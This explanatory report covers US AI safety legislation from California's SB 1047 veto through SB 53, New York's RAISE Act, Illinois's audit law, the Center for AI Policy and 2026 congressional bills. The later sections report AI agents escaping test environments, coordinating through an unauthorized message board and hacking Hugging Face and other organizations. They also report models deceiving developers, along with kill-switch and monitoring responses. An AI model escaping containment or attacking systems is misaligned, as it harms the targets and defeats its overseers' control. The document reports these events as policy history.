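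Both sides also used polls. Supporters accused the opposition of asking biased questions. A later poll, worded jointly by people from both sides, found Californians in favor of the bill by 62% to 25%.

### The opposition

The formal opponents at the June hearing were industry trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill. OpenAI argued in an August letter that the federal government, not individual states, should regulate the security risks of frontier models.

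Andreessen Horowitz ran the most visible campaign against the bill. Astral Codex Ten calls the campaign dishonest but doubts that the firm had the most political influence. Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, organized a letter from founders. Its chief executive, Garry Tan, was one of several prominent investors who opposed the bill. California's lobbying reports don't show how much either side spent on this bill alone.

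Academic critics included Yann LeCun, also Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, both of Stanford. Ng preferred laws against specific abuses such as deepfake pornography. A group of California Democrats in Congress cited Li's Fortune article in their letter against the bill. Nancy Pelosi also cited it and called Li California's top AI academic. According to an article quoted by Astral Codex Ten, none of them mentioned that Li had founded a billion-dollar AI startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Readers should have known about the connection, though her investors' views don't make her argument wrong. On the sponsors' side, Hendrycks gave up his equity in an AI company after critics called it a conflict of interest.

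Some opponents said the bill was a plot by big AI companies to burden smaller rivals. Astral Codex Ten says the opposition of OpenAI, Google and Meta proved this "exactly wrong". Their opposition does make a joint plot very unlikely. But a law can favor large firms that didn't ask for it, and two sizable companies, Anthropic and xAI, eventually sided with the bill's supporters.

### Startups and open models

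The simplest objection was that the bill would crush startups. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power, and that the required risk assessments largely matched what the big developers already claimed to do. That is a good answer for a startup with $20 million, which couldn't afford to train a covered model, but not for startups that build on free models from larger companies and would suffer if those companies stopped releasing them.

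Open models are free, and anyone can download and change their weights. Early on, critics feared that the bill's shutdown rule would force companies to put a kill switch in models they gave away. The committee answered that the rule covered only models that developers control. Its summary of the June text was less clear, because it applied the words "controlled by a developer" to modified copies but not to the original model. The final text applied them to both. Li's warning that a kill switch would destroy open-source AI is therefore wrong about the bill that Newsom received.

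The duty to take reasonable care was a bigger problem for open models. It extended to copies that other people had modified, even if the original developer no longer controlled them. *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) described liability for models that developers "directly control", which fits the shutdown rule better than the liability rule. Before publishing the weights of a covered model, Meta would have had to consider whether a terrorist could remove the safeguards and use the model to help build a weapon. If so, and if nothing could reduce the danger, Meta might not have been able to publish it. Supporters wanted that result, but it would have restricted open models.

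A drafting error may have weakened this duty. In June, a fine-tuned copy counted as a "derivative" of the original model, and so remained the original developer's responsibility, if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. By August this definition also included the new $10 million figure, so a copy counted only if the fine-tuning cost more than that. Taken literally, a copy altered for $50,000 was not a derivative, though people worried most about cheap alterations. A court might have looked for a more sensible reading, but the mistake gives some support to the complaint that the bill was hard to interpret.

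### Vague duties and federal authority

Critics also disliked how much depended on the word "reasonable". Supporters replied that AI companies already had a duty of care under state law. The Senate Judiciary Committee cited section 1714 of the Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill". But SB 1047 went further than that section, which mainly helps injured people sue afterwards. The bill would have required precautions before anyone was hurt and given the attorney general power to enforce them.

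The bill gave courts some guidance by letting them consider the quality of a company's protocol, whether the company followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of other developers with similarly powerful models. But the first company to build a new kind of model would have no one to be compared with, and the bill never defined "mass casualties". This vagueness was probably hard to avoid. If the bill had listed exact tests for a technology that changes every few months, opponents could have complained that it would soon be out of date.

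The federal objection was that catastrophic risks are a matter of national security and need one national rule. The bill did not apply where it conflicted with federal law or a federal contract, and it required developers to consider guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute. These provisions would not have stopped other states from passing different laws, a concern that later fueled the fight over preemption. In 2024, however, Congress had passed no comparable law that the bill could interfere with.

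### What Newsom objected to

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, rejected the argument that regulation should be left to Congress. He wrote that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress didn't act, and agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe. He objected instead to how the bill chose which models to regulate.

Newsom first argued that the focus on large, expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He was right that the bill wouldn't have reached such models. The state agency could have adjusted the computing threshold from 2027, but it couldn't have gone below the $100 million floor. That floor was meant to protect small companies, though, and opponents had been demanding more protection for them. Astral Codex Ten doubts that anybody opposed the bill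 because it covered too few models, and Newsom didn't propose covering more.

Newsom also argued that the bill ignored how people use AI. He wrote that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, and that it didn't consider whether a system was used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data. The bill did require audits and a safety protocol for a covered model sold only to write emails, but it set no standards for writing emails. The required tests and safeguards concerned mass casualties and damage on a similar scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.

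Rules about use work well when the user is a hospital or a bank that can be inspected, but they do much less to stop a terrorist. Astral Codex Ten makes this point by asking whether al-Qaeda would comply with California's regulations. Newsom's argument would have been stronger against a bill about hiring or medical decisions, because for the harms that SB 1047 covered, the developer is often the only party that can take precautions.

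Newsom also wanted rules that were based on evidence and could keep pace with the technology. The bill did require the state to update the computing thresholds every year in light of scientific literature and technical developments. Newsom praised the evidence-based work of the AI Safety Institute, whose guidance developers had to consider under the bill. But they only had to consider it, not follow it, and nobody in 2024 had much evidence about which safety tests predicted catastrophes.

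The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied to Newsom's veto message line by line. He described the required safeguards as mostly having a policy, telling the state what it was, and following it. That understates the bill, which also banned unreasonably risky releases and let the attorney general sue over them. Newsom said almost nothing about those provisions in his message. He also didn't discuss liability, audits, the shutdown rule or open models, though these were among the main issues the two sides had fought over for months.

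### Explanations for the veto

Supporters looked for other motives partly because Newsom's veto message didn't match the debate over the bill. Astral Codex Ten points to Ron Conway, an investor and one of Newsom's closest allies. Conway gave $200,000 to the campaign against Newsom's 2021 recall and helped organize the technology industry behind the governor. According to the blog, Conway apparently lobbied against SB 1047, and Tan and the investor Reid Hoffman were other influential opponents. This shows that opponents had good access to Newsom, but not that he was repaying a favor. Astral Codex Ten also admits to not understanding why Conway cared so much about the bill.

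A more generous explanation, from one of the blog's own sources, is that Newsom sincerely preferred to regulate applications of AI. This fits with his worry about innovation and with the more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks he had signed in the previous month. His veto message begins by noting that California has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and a governor could worry about losing their taxes without any prompting from donors. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action used the same figure against the veto, arguing that a veto in the industry's home state was a setback for responsible AI development everywhere.

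Newsom's later conduct is better evidence of why he vetoed SB 1047 than his donor list is. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which also applies only to the largest models but requires much less of their developers. It is therefore unlikely that he objected to SB 1047 mainly because it left out small models. Most likely he thought it required too much of the companies, though outsiders cannot tell how much the companies' lobbying led him to that view.

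The Legislature needed a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override the veto, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The bill had originally passed with more than enough votes in the Senate but six too few in the Assembly, and the Legislature did not pursue an override.

Some supporters warned that the industry had rejected the mildest terms it would ever be offered, and that the next bill would come from people who liked technology companies far less. Rob Wiblin asked whether people worried about extinction should now work with unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation to write one big AI bill. Ball urged them not to, and suggested they break SB 1047 into parts and seek agreement on audits, whistleblower protection or transparency one at a time.

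## California's SB 53 and the state laws that followed

On 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed Wiener's narrower SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It requires large AI developers to publish and follow plans for preventing catastrophes, but lets each company decide what its plan says. New York followed in December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, which added a requirement for yearly outside audits.

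### The governor's expert group

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three people to report on how California should govern frontier AI. One was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had written an article against the bill that its opponents cited. The others were Jennifer Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state supreme court who was leading the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace at the time. They released a draft in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June.

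*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose how they assess and limit risks, and outsiders have ways to check, including whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and a system for reporting harmful incidents. The report took no position on any bill.

Bommasani and colleagues also took a broad view of evidence, counting simulations, adversarial testing and comparisons with other industries as well as harms that had already happened. This mattered because Newsom had asked for rules based on evidence, which opponents could have taken to mean waiting for a disaster. Legislators could now answer the complaint that AI catastrophes were hypothetical by citing the governor's own experts.

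Advocates drew heavily on the report. In a letter supporting SB 53, the Secure AI Project matched four of the bill's main provisions to passages in the report, while acknowledging that the report endorsed no specific legislation. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces much of the letter.

### How Wiener rebuilt the bill

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, before the experts had published anything. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53*, the first version protected whistleblowers and included a plan for CalCompute, the public computing cluster from SB 1047. The Senate passed the bill 37–0 in May. On 9 July, three weeks after the final report, Wiener announced he would add transparency rules. Encode AI (2025) welcomed the change as a way to put the experts' recommendations into law.

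Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had both sponsored SB 1047, sponsored SB 53 with the Secure AI Project. SB 1047's other sponsor, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, is not among the 48 supporters listed in the Senate analysis. The list includes the state's labor federation, the California Democratic Party, the University of California and many AI safety groups.

Eight business associations registered opposition to SB 53. OpenAI, Google and Meta, which had opposed SB 1047 under their own names, are not listed as opponents. They may have found SB 53 easier to accept, or they may have let trade associations argue for them.

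The July version was considerably stronger than the law. On 5 September, a week before the final votes, Wiener amended it to meet opponents' concerns. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes made since the committee's previous vote, including these:

- The bill no longer required independent audits from 2030.
- The revenue at which a company counts as "large" rose from $100 million to $500 million.
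- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.
- The attorney general could no longer change by regulation which developers the law covers.
- Companies would have to report some kinds of incident only if they caused actual harm.

Anthropic endorsed the bill three days later. It was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Anthropic (2025) said it would have preferred a federal law, but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". Because the endorsement came after the cuts, it doesn't show whether Anthropic would have accepted the July version or whether it asked for the cuts.

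The Assembly passed SB 53 on 12 September. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists 59 votes in favor, 11 more than SB 1047 had received. The Senate analysis gives 45–7, but it was written before the roll call was available. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

The Office of the Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), includes a joint statement from Li, Chayes and Cuéllar saying that the law moved the state towards the principles in their report. Newsom could now use Li's name to defend the law, although opponents had used it against Wiener's bill a year earlier.

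### What SB 53 requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the enacted text of the law, defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, together with its affiliates.

A startup that trained such a model but earned $80 million would have to publish only basic facts when it released the model, such as its intended uses and the languages it supports. It would also have to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. A large developer such as OpenAI or Google must also publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it decides that a model is dangerous, what it does in that case, how it protects the model's weights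 from theft, and whether it uses outside evaluators. It must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model and send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

The company must comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. This is the main change from the earlier system, in which the leading developers had published such plans voluntarily and could ignore them. But the company can rewrite the framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. For example, if it had promised to delay any model that could help a novice build a biological weapon, it could legally weaken that promise later, as long as it disclosed the change.

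The table compares SB 53 with the bill Newsom vetoed and the laws in New York and Illinois. The New York column includes the changes Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated before signing. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the New York and Illinois laws as similar to California's.

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
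|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that used over 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing power | Developers of models that used over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Developers of models that used over 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers |
| Published safety plan | Required | Required | Required, "in detail" | Required |
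| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Required |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Start date | Vetoed in September 2024 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Enacted in July 2026 |

The bills also differ on liability. SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's duty of reasonable care and its ban on unreasonably risky releases, so a company can release a dangerous model as long as it tells the truth about it and follows its own plan. New York's law doesn't ban such releases either.

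Penalties are also much lower than under SB 1047, where they would have risen with the cost of training. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. New York can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Fines of this size probably wouldn't deter a company that expected to earn billions from a model, although bad publicity or a lawsuit might.

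On 19 December, Anthropic became the first major developer to publish its compliance plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill first. Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced it on 5 March 2025, and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in the Senate later that month. Both chambers approved it in June, before Wiener added his transparency rules to SB 53. The bill covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power and, like SB 1047, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

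Hochul took almost all the time the law gave her to decide, and the bill would have died if she hadn't signed it by the end of the year. Technology companies lobbied against it during those months. She first proposed replacing nearly all of the bill's text with language modeled on SB 53. Bores and Gounardes resisted, and the two sides agreed to use California's text as the base, with some additions. New York kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, funded by fees on those developers.

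New York handles such deals through chapter amendments, in which the governor signs the bill as passed and the legislature promises to amend it early in the next session. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, eight days after President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. OpenAI and Anthropic said they supported the result. Leading the Future, the election network funded partly by OpenAI's president, set out to defeat Bores in his run for Congress.

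The laws' wording also differs, which could matter in court. California asks a company to describe its "approach" to a risk, while New York asks it to describe in detail how it handles the risk. A page of general principles could satisfy California's wording but would be harder to defend in New York.

New York's experience suggests that a mild law in one state can weaken a stronger bill in another. Hochul could use SB 53, which a Democratic governor had signed and Anthropic had endorsed, as a model, and so ask for much less than her legislature had passed without appearing to oppose regulation. But without that model she might have vetoed the original bill, in which case SB 53 saved the RAISE Act instead of weakening it. She used nearly the whole signing period, which suggests that a veto was possible.

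### Illinois and outside audits

The idea of requiring audits predates the Illinois law. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues noted that legislators in Illinois and New York were considering bills that combined published safety plans with yearly third-party audits. California's bill also included an audit requirement until that September. Of the three states, only Illinois enacted one.

SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire qualified independent auditors every year from 2028 to examine their work on catastrophic risk. Encode promoted the bill, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, even though OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which also required yearly audits. OpenAI may have supported SB 315 partly because the leading developers were already working with outside evaluators by 2026. It may also have preferred a moderate law to what might come later.

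*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% of Americans supported mandatory independent safety standards, even if they slowed AI development. Legislators would still have to decide who should do the checking and who should pay for it.

Kalkar and colleagues think those questions determine whether audits are worth having. Today, evaluators mostly depend on companies to invite or hire them. Developers have limited what evaluators can see and given them very little time, and evaluation methods are still immature. An Illinois auditor could therefore approve a company's risk assessment without enough access to know whether it was right. The state has two years to address this before the first audits, but the field currently lacks agreed standards for audits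 and auditors.

Other states have moved more cautiously. In May 2026 Connecticut created a pilot program in which the state may choose up to five expert organizations to assess AI systems. Virginia asked a state commission to study whether such organizations would be useful.

### Campaigns in Republican-led states

Encode and the Secure AI Project also took the SB 53 model to Republican-controlled states. In Nebraska, they lobbied for the Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act, which would require companies that run AI chatbots to submit safety plans, adopt a formal system for reducing risks, and publish the material. A Utah bill by Republican representative Doug Fiefia was very similar.

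In Tennessee, both organizations registered lobbyists before two Republicans introduced a bill on safety plans. The organizations also ran a local group called Tennesseans for AI Safety, which publicized a commissioned poll showing overwhelming support for the bill. The Washington Examiner describes this as the method they used in each state. The similarities in timing and text make that fairly convincing, though a legislator who already wants an AI bill has good reason to use a draft that another state has tried.

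Critics told the paper that rigid plans could burden companies and that different laws in each state would create uncertainty. The Trump administration also opposed all three states' efforts.

These campaigns do not appear to have produced a law like SB 53. In September 2026 Jefferson Public Radio named only New York and Illinois as states with similar laws, and Encode's list of wins includes no other state safety law. Like California, both states had Democratic governors and legislatures. The Republican bills may still have shown Congress that both parties have concerns about AI.

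### California returns to audits and shutdowns

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, directs the state's Government Operations Agency to designate independent verification organizations, expert groups that have shown they can assess AI systems. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets rules for their independence. Neither law requires frontier developers to hire an auditor.

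Nine days later, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, whether California should require auditors inside AI laboratories, outside verification of safety frameworks, and an emergency "kill switch". By then, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of testing environments and attacked other organizations' computers, and a researcher had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Newsom also brought forward the deadlines in the new laws. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the agency must now publish its criteria for verification organizations by May 2027.

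The attacks exposed a gap in SB 53. The law treats loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. If an agent escapes a test and hacks a company without hurting anybody, the incident would usually fall outside that definition. The agent's developer might still have to report it under a separate clause on models that deceive their developers, but only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increased the risk of catastrophe. Newsom asked the agencies how to cover a wider range of such incidents.

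The recommendations, published on 18 November, drew on advice from four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who had also reviewed the 2025 report. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describe the main proposals. The state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would report critical incidents within 48 hours and prove that they could shut their models down. If a company refused to contain a dangerous model, the state could order an immediate shutdown. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

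The experts also addressed the auditors' dependence on the companies. Rif Saurous, of the testing nonprofit METR, had told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories to keep working with them. The experts recommended letting the state revoke an auditor's license and suggested that officials consider assigning auditors to companies. That would help with the conflict of interest, though the state would need staff who could tell a good evaluation from a poor one.

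Anthropic welcomed the discussion of independent evaluation in a statement from Cuéllar, who had co-led the 2025 report and was now the company's chief global affairs officer. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with the Legislature on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority".

### Did the sponsors concede too much?

SB 53 dropped most of the SB 1047 provisions that could have stopped a company from doing something dangerous. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told legislators in a letter that the requirements for large companies were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Anyone who thought in 2024 that developers needed a legal duty to prevent catastrophes had no reason to change their mind just because developers now had to publish their plans.

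The final SB 53 is better compared with its July 2025 version than with SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. He might have signed the July version, because its audits would have started only in 2030 and his experts had recommended outside evaluation. However, Wiener thanked the administration for helping to "refine" the bill, which suggests that the governor's office had a say in the final terms. Outsiders can't tell whether the sponsors conceded more than they had to.

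The other reading is that SB 53 gave later legislators something to build on. The Office of the Governor of California claims in *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* that other states have copied the law. New York clearly did, but it replaced stronger provisions with ones modeled on SB 53. Illinois is a better example of building on the law because it kept the same general approach and added audits. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) finds that governments around the world are converging on published safety plans. California isn't solely responsible for this, since the European Union's code of practice appeared two months before SB 53 became law.

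Newsom's order of September 2026 is the best evidence for this reading. In it, he asked how outsiders could verify the frameworks that SB 53 already required and how to widen the reporting system it had created. The November recommendations would also restore the protection for contractors that Wiener had removed a year before. Amending a law is usually easier than passing a new one, and the state already had the definitions and an office to receive reports.

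The AI agents' attacks probably did more than SB 53 to change Newsom's mind. He had rejected a shutdown rule in 2024 and signed a law without one in 2025, and he asked for one only after the attacks. SB 53 seems to have had more effect on where the new rules would go than on the demand for them. On the evidence so far, the sponsors were right to accept SB 53, but the case for that will be much stronger if the Legislature adopts the November proposals. So far, California has regained only a way to approve auditors, and developers are not required to hire them.

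## Safety bills in Congress, from the Center for AI Policy's model law to 2026

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) wrote a complete safety law for advanced AI and wanted Congress to pass it. Four volunteers with no political experience launched the group in June 2023, and it closed in 2025. Members of Congress have since proposed several safety bills of their own, most of them after OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July 2026. None had become law by the start of December.

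### CAIP's model law

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) published its Responsible AI Act, a model bill it hoped a legislator would adopt, in April 2024 and revised it a year later. The revision relied less on government officials and administrative law and more on private auditors, because CAIP wanted Republican support.

Under the revised bill, developers of the most advanced AI systems would have to pay for audits of catastrophic risk. A small new federal office would check the audits and could block a system's deployment if the audits didn't satisfy the office. Green-Lowe, CAIP's director, wanted the office to have special hiring powers, since it would need people who could tell when an audit was wrong.

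Several other provisions would have supported the audits:

- Everyone who contributed to a catastrophe would be liable for all of the damage, so a developer couldn't escape by handing risky work to a partner with no money.
- The federal government could sue over major security risks, and groups of victims could sue if they had lost at least $1 billion.
- The largest data centers would have to meet minimum security standards and know who their customers were.
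- Wholesalers that sold at least 100 specialized AI chips in a quarter would have to report it.
- The government would have limited emergency powers. CAIP did not call for a pause in AI development, but it wanted the government to be able to impose one.

CAIP had aimed the bill narrowly. Because of the $1 billion minimum, a hospital chain that lost $300 million to an AI-driven cyberattack couldn't have used this right to sue on its own, though it might have had a case under ordinary state law.

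### Four hundred meetings

CAIP relied mainly on half-hour meetings with congressional aides. Its staff met most of the aides who handled AI about once a quarter, and held 406 meetings in less than two years. They also organized panels on subjects such as AI and music, which attracted aides who wouldn't have attended an event about catastrophic risks. In February 2025, teams from 14 universities demonstrated AI risks on Capitol Hill. Green-Lowe wrote that many aides had never heard that AI could threaten public safety on a catastrophic scale.

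It is hard to tell what the meetings achieved. Green-Lowe said that three congressional offices had accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills, for example to give a safety office more power. He wouldn't name the offices because that would have broken Washington etiquette. None of the three bills passed. His list of achievements doesn't include anyone introducing the Responsible AI Act itself.

CAIP publicly endorsed about a dozen bills, including the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have put $5 million toward ways for companies that sell synthetic DNA to verify their customers. A terrorist could use AI to design a dangerous sequence and then order it by mail. According to Green-Lowe, CAIP was the only organization listed as endorsing the bill, which he found "pretty insane". The lack of other endorsements is surprising because many groups say they worry about AI and biological weapons.

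### Why CAIP closed

In 2025 Green-Lowe announced that CAIP would shut down unless it found new money within 30 days. He blamed the AI safety movement's donors for spending too much on research and too little on persuading Congress. Some people who knew those donors thought CAIP's own mistakes mattered more. They said it had hired too quickly, which left some employees in jobs that didn't suit them and the group short of technical expertise. Staff also disagreed about its direction, and two founding members left early. Donors also worried more generally that clumsy advocacy could turn AI safety into a partisan cause.

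Green-Lowe's own account supports some of this criticism. Most of the original volunteers quit soon after CAIP made its first professional hires, and for a long time he ran the organization, wrote its legislation and raised its money. CAIP didn't have its full staff of ten until January 2025, a few months before his appeal. Given that history, a donor could reasonably have refused to fund CAIP while still wanting someone to do its work.

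CAIP had expected its contacts to be most useful after a "warning shot", an AI accident serious enough to make Congress want a strong law. Such an accident happened about a year after CAIP closed.

### Smaller requests

Other groups asked Congress for less, including a legal basis for the federal AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration created the institute in 2023, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It tests AI models, but no statute established it, so an administration could close it without congressional approval. In October 2024, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, organized a letter from more than 60 companies and nonprofits asking Congress to make it permanent. Committees in both chambers had already approved bills to do so, but the bills died when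 that Congress ended. The trade association has since endorsed a broader bill on the security of AI systems, according to House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act*.

A second request was protection for employees who report dangers at AI companies. CAIP drafted model text for this, and the CAIS Action Fund lists it among its priorities. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has sponsored the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the House. In April 2026, he and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, also included whistleblower support in a package of more than 20 earlier proposals, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Congress has passed neither the act nor the package. The idea has supporters in both parties and needs no new agency, so its failure reflects how Congress works more than opposition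 to AI safety.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, moved closer to CAIP's position. They had published a one-page framework in September 2023, and Green-Lowe complained that they never turned it into legislation. In September 2025, after CAIP had closed, they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill, which also has not become law, would require developers to put advanced models through a Department of Energy testing program before release.

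### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI didn't notice for about a week. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorized message board and roughly 700 of them had joined the attack. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their agents had also left tests and hacked other organizations.

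Lawmakers now wanted to meet people CAIP had once struggled to interest them in. The blog thezvi quotes Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Soares had arranged to meet one representative in September, but about six members came through the room with questions such as "How much time do we have?" The blog also credits the book with convincing Representative Greg Casar of the danger before the attack.

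Ten House members, three of them Republicans, wrote to House leaders on 15 September asking them to take up AI safety legislation immediately. They argued that Congress could not rely on companies to decide which incidents to disclose, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. The House was about to leave until after the midterm elections. The break began a day early because Speaker Mike Johnson canceled that Thursday's votes, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

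### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The bill would require large AI companies to keep a working method of slowing or shutting down their systems and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. After such an incident, the department could order a shutdown, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

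The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed the bill as a way to keep "a foot ready at the brake" in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*. The AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI also backed it, according to a Politico report reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. ControlAI supplied the material for 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a grassroots lobbying page with a script for people to read when they phone their representative.

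Lieu and Moran were already working on such legislation when the attack brought it attention. The text on Lieu's website, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), has a drafting date of 13 July, more than a week before OpenAI's disclosure, and Moran had introduced a bill on incident reporting in June. Critics nevertheless called the kill switch bill a panicked response to one incident. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) uses the phrase "knee-jerk reaction".

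The early draft may also explain why the bill fits the attack poorly. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents that happen outside structured testing, but the attack began inside a test, with a model OpenAI hadn't released. Homeland Security might therefore have had no power to act on the attack that made the bill famous.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute made a better objection in Reason. He doubted that the government could act quickly enough to stop a cyberattack, and warned that companies might do the minimum the law required and stop competing on safety. The bill's strongest provision answers part of this objection by requiring the company to have its own shutdown method ready, whether or not the government uses its power. It is harder to say whether regulation would make companies complacent, but in July they were competing on safety without such a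 law, and OpenAI still took a week to notice the attack.

### The Sanders–Casar ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and unveiled the bill on 23 September. It includes a "corporate death penalty", which would force companies that broke the law to dissolve, as well as the permanent ban, the pause and the prison terms. The new federal department would monitor advanced systems for dangerous capabilities, supervise their removal and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. The United States would also seek international agreements to stop other countries from building superintelligence, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

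According to a summary of the bill, its definition of superintelligence covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. This is much broader than what ControlAI wants to prohibit, which is AI vastly more capable than people. On some readings, the definition could cover systems that companies already sell. That ambiguity would be a problem for researchers, who would need to know whether their work put them at risk of 20 years in prison.

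Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill in a personal capacity. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, told the Associated Press that an "existential catastrophe" was the most likely result of the current path. The AP also reported that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The bill may have helped sponsors of milder bills, who can now present themselves as the alternative. Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, complains that people in Washington talk as though the only choices were doing nothing and banning AI altogether.

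### Two bills from Gottheimer and Lawler

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, have proposed one mild bill and one fairly strict one. Sabin (2026) first reported the mild one, the Stop Rogue AI Act, in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for finding AI agents on a computer network, checking who built them, monitoring them and cutting off their access.

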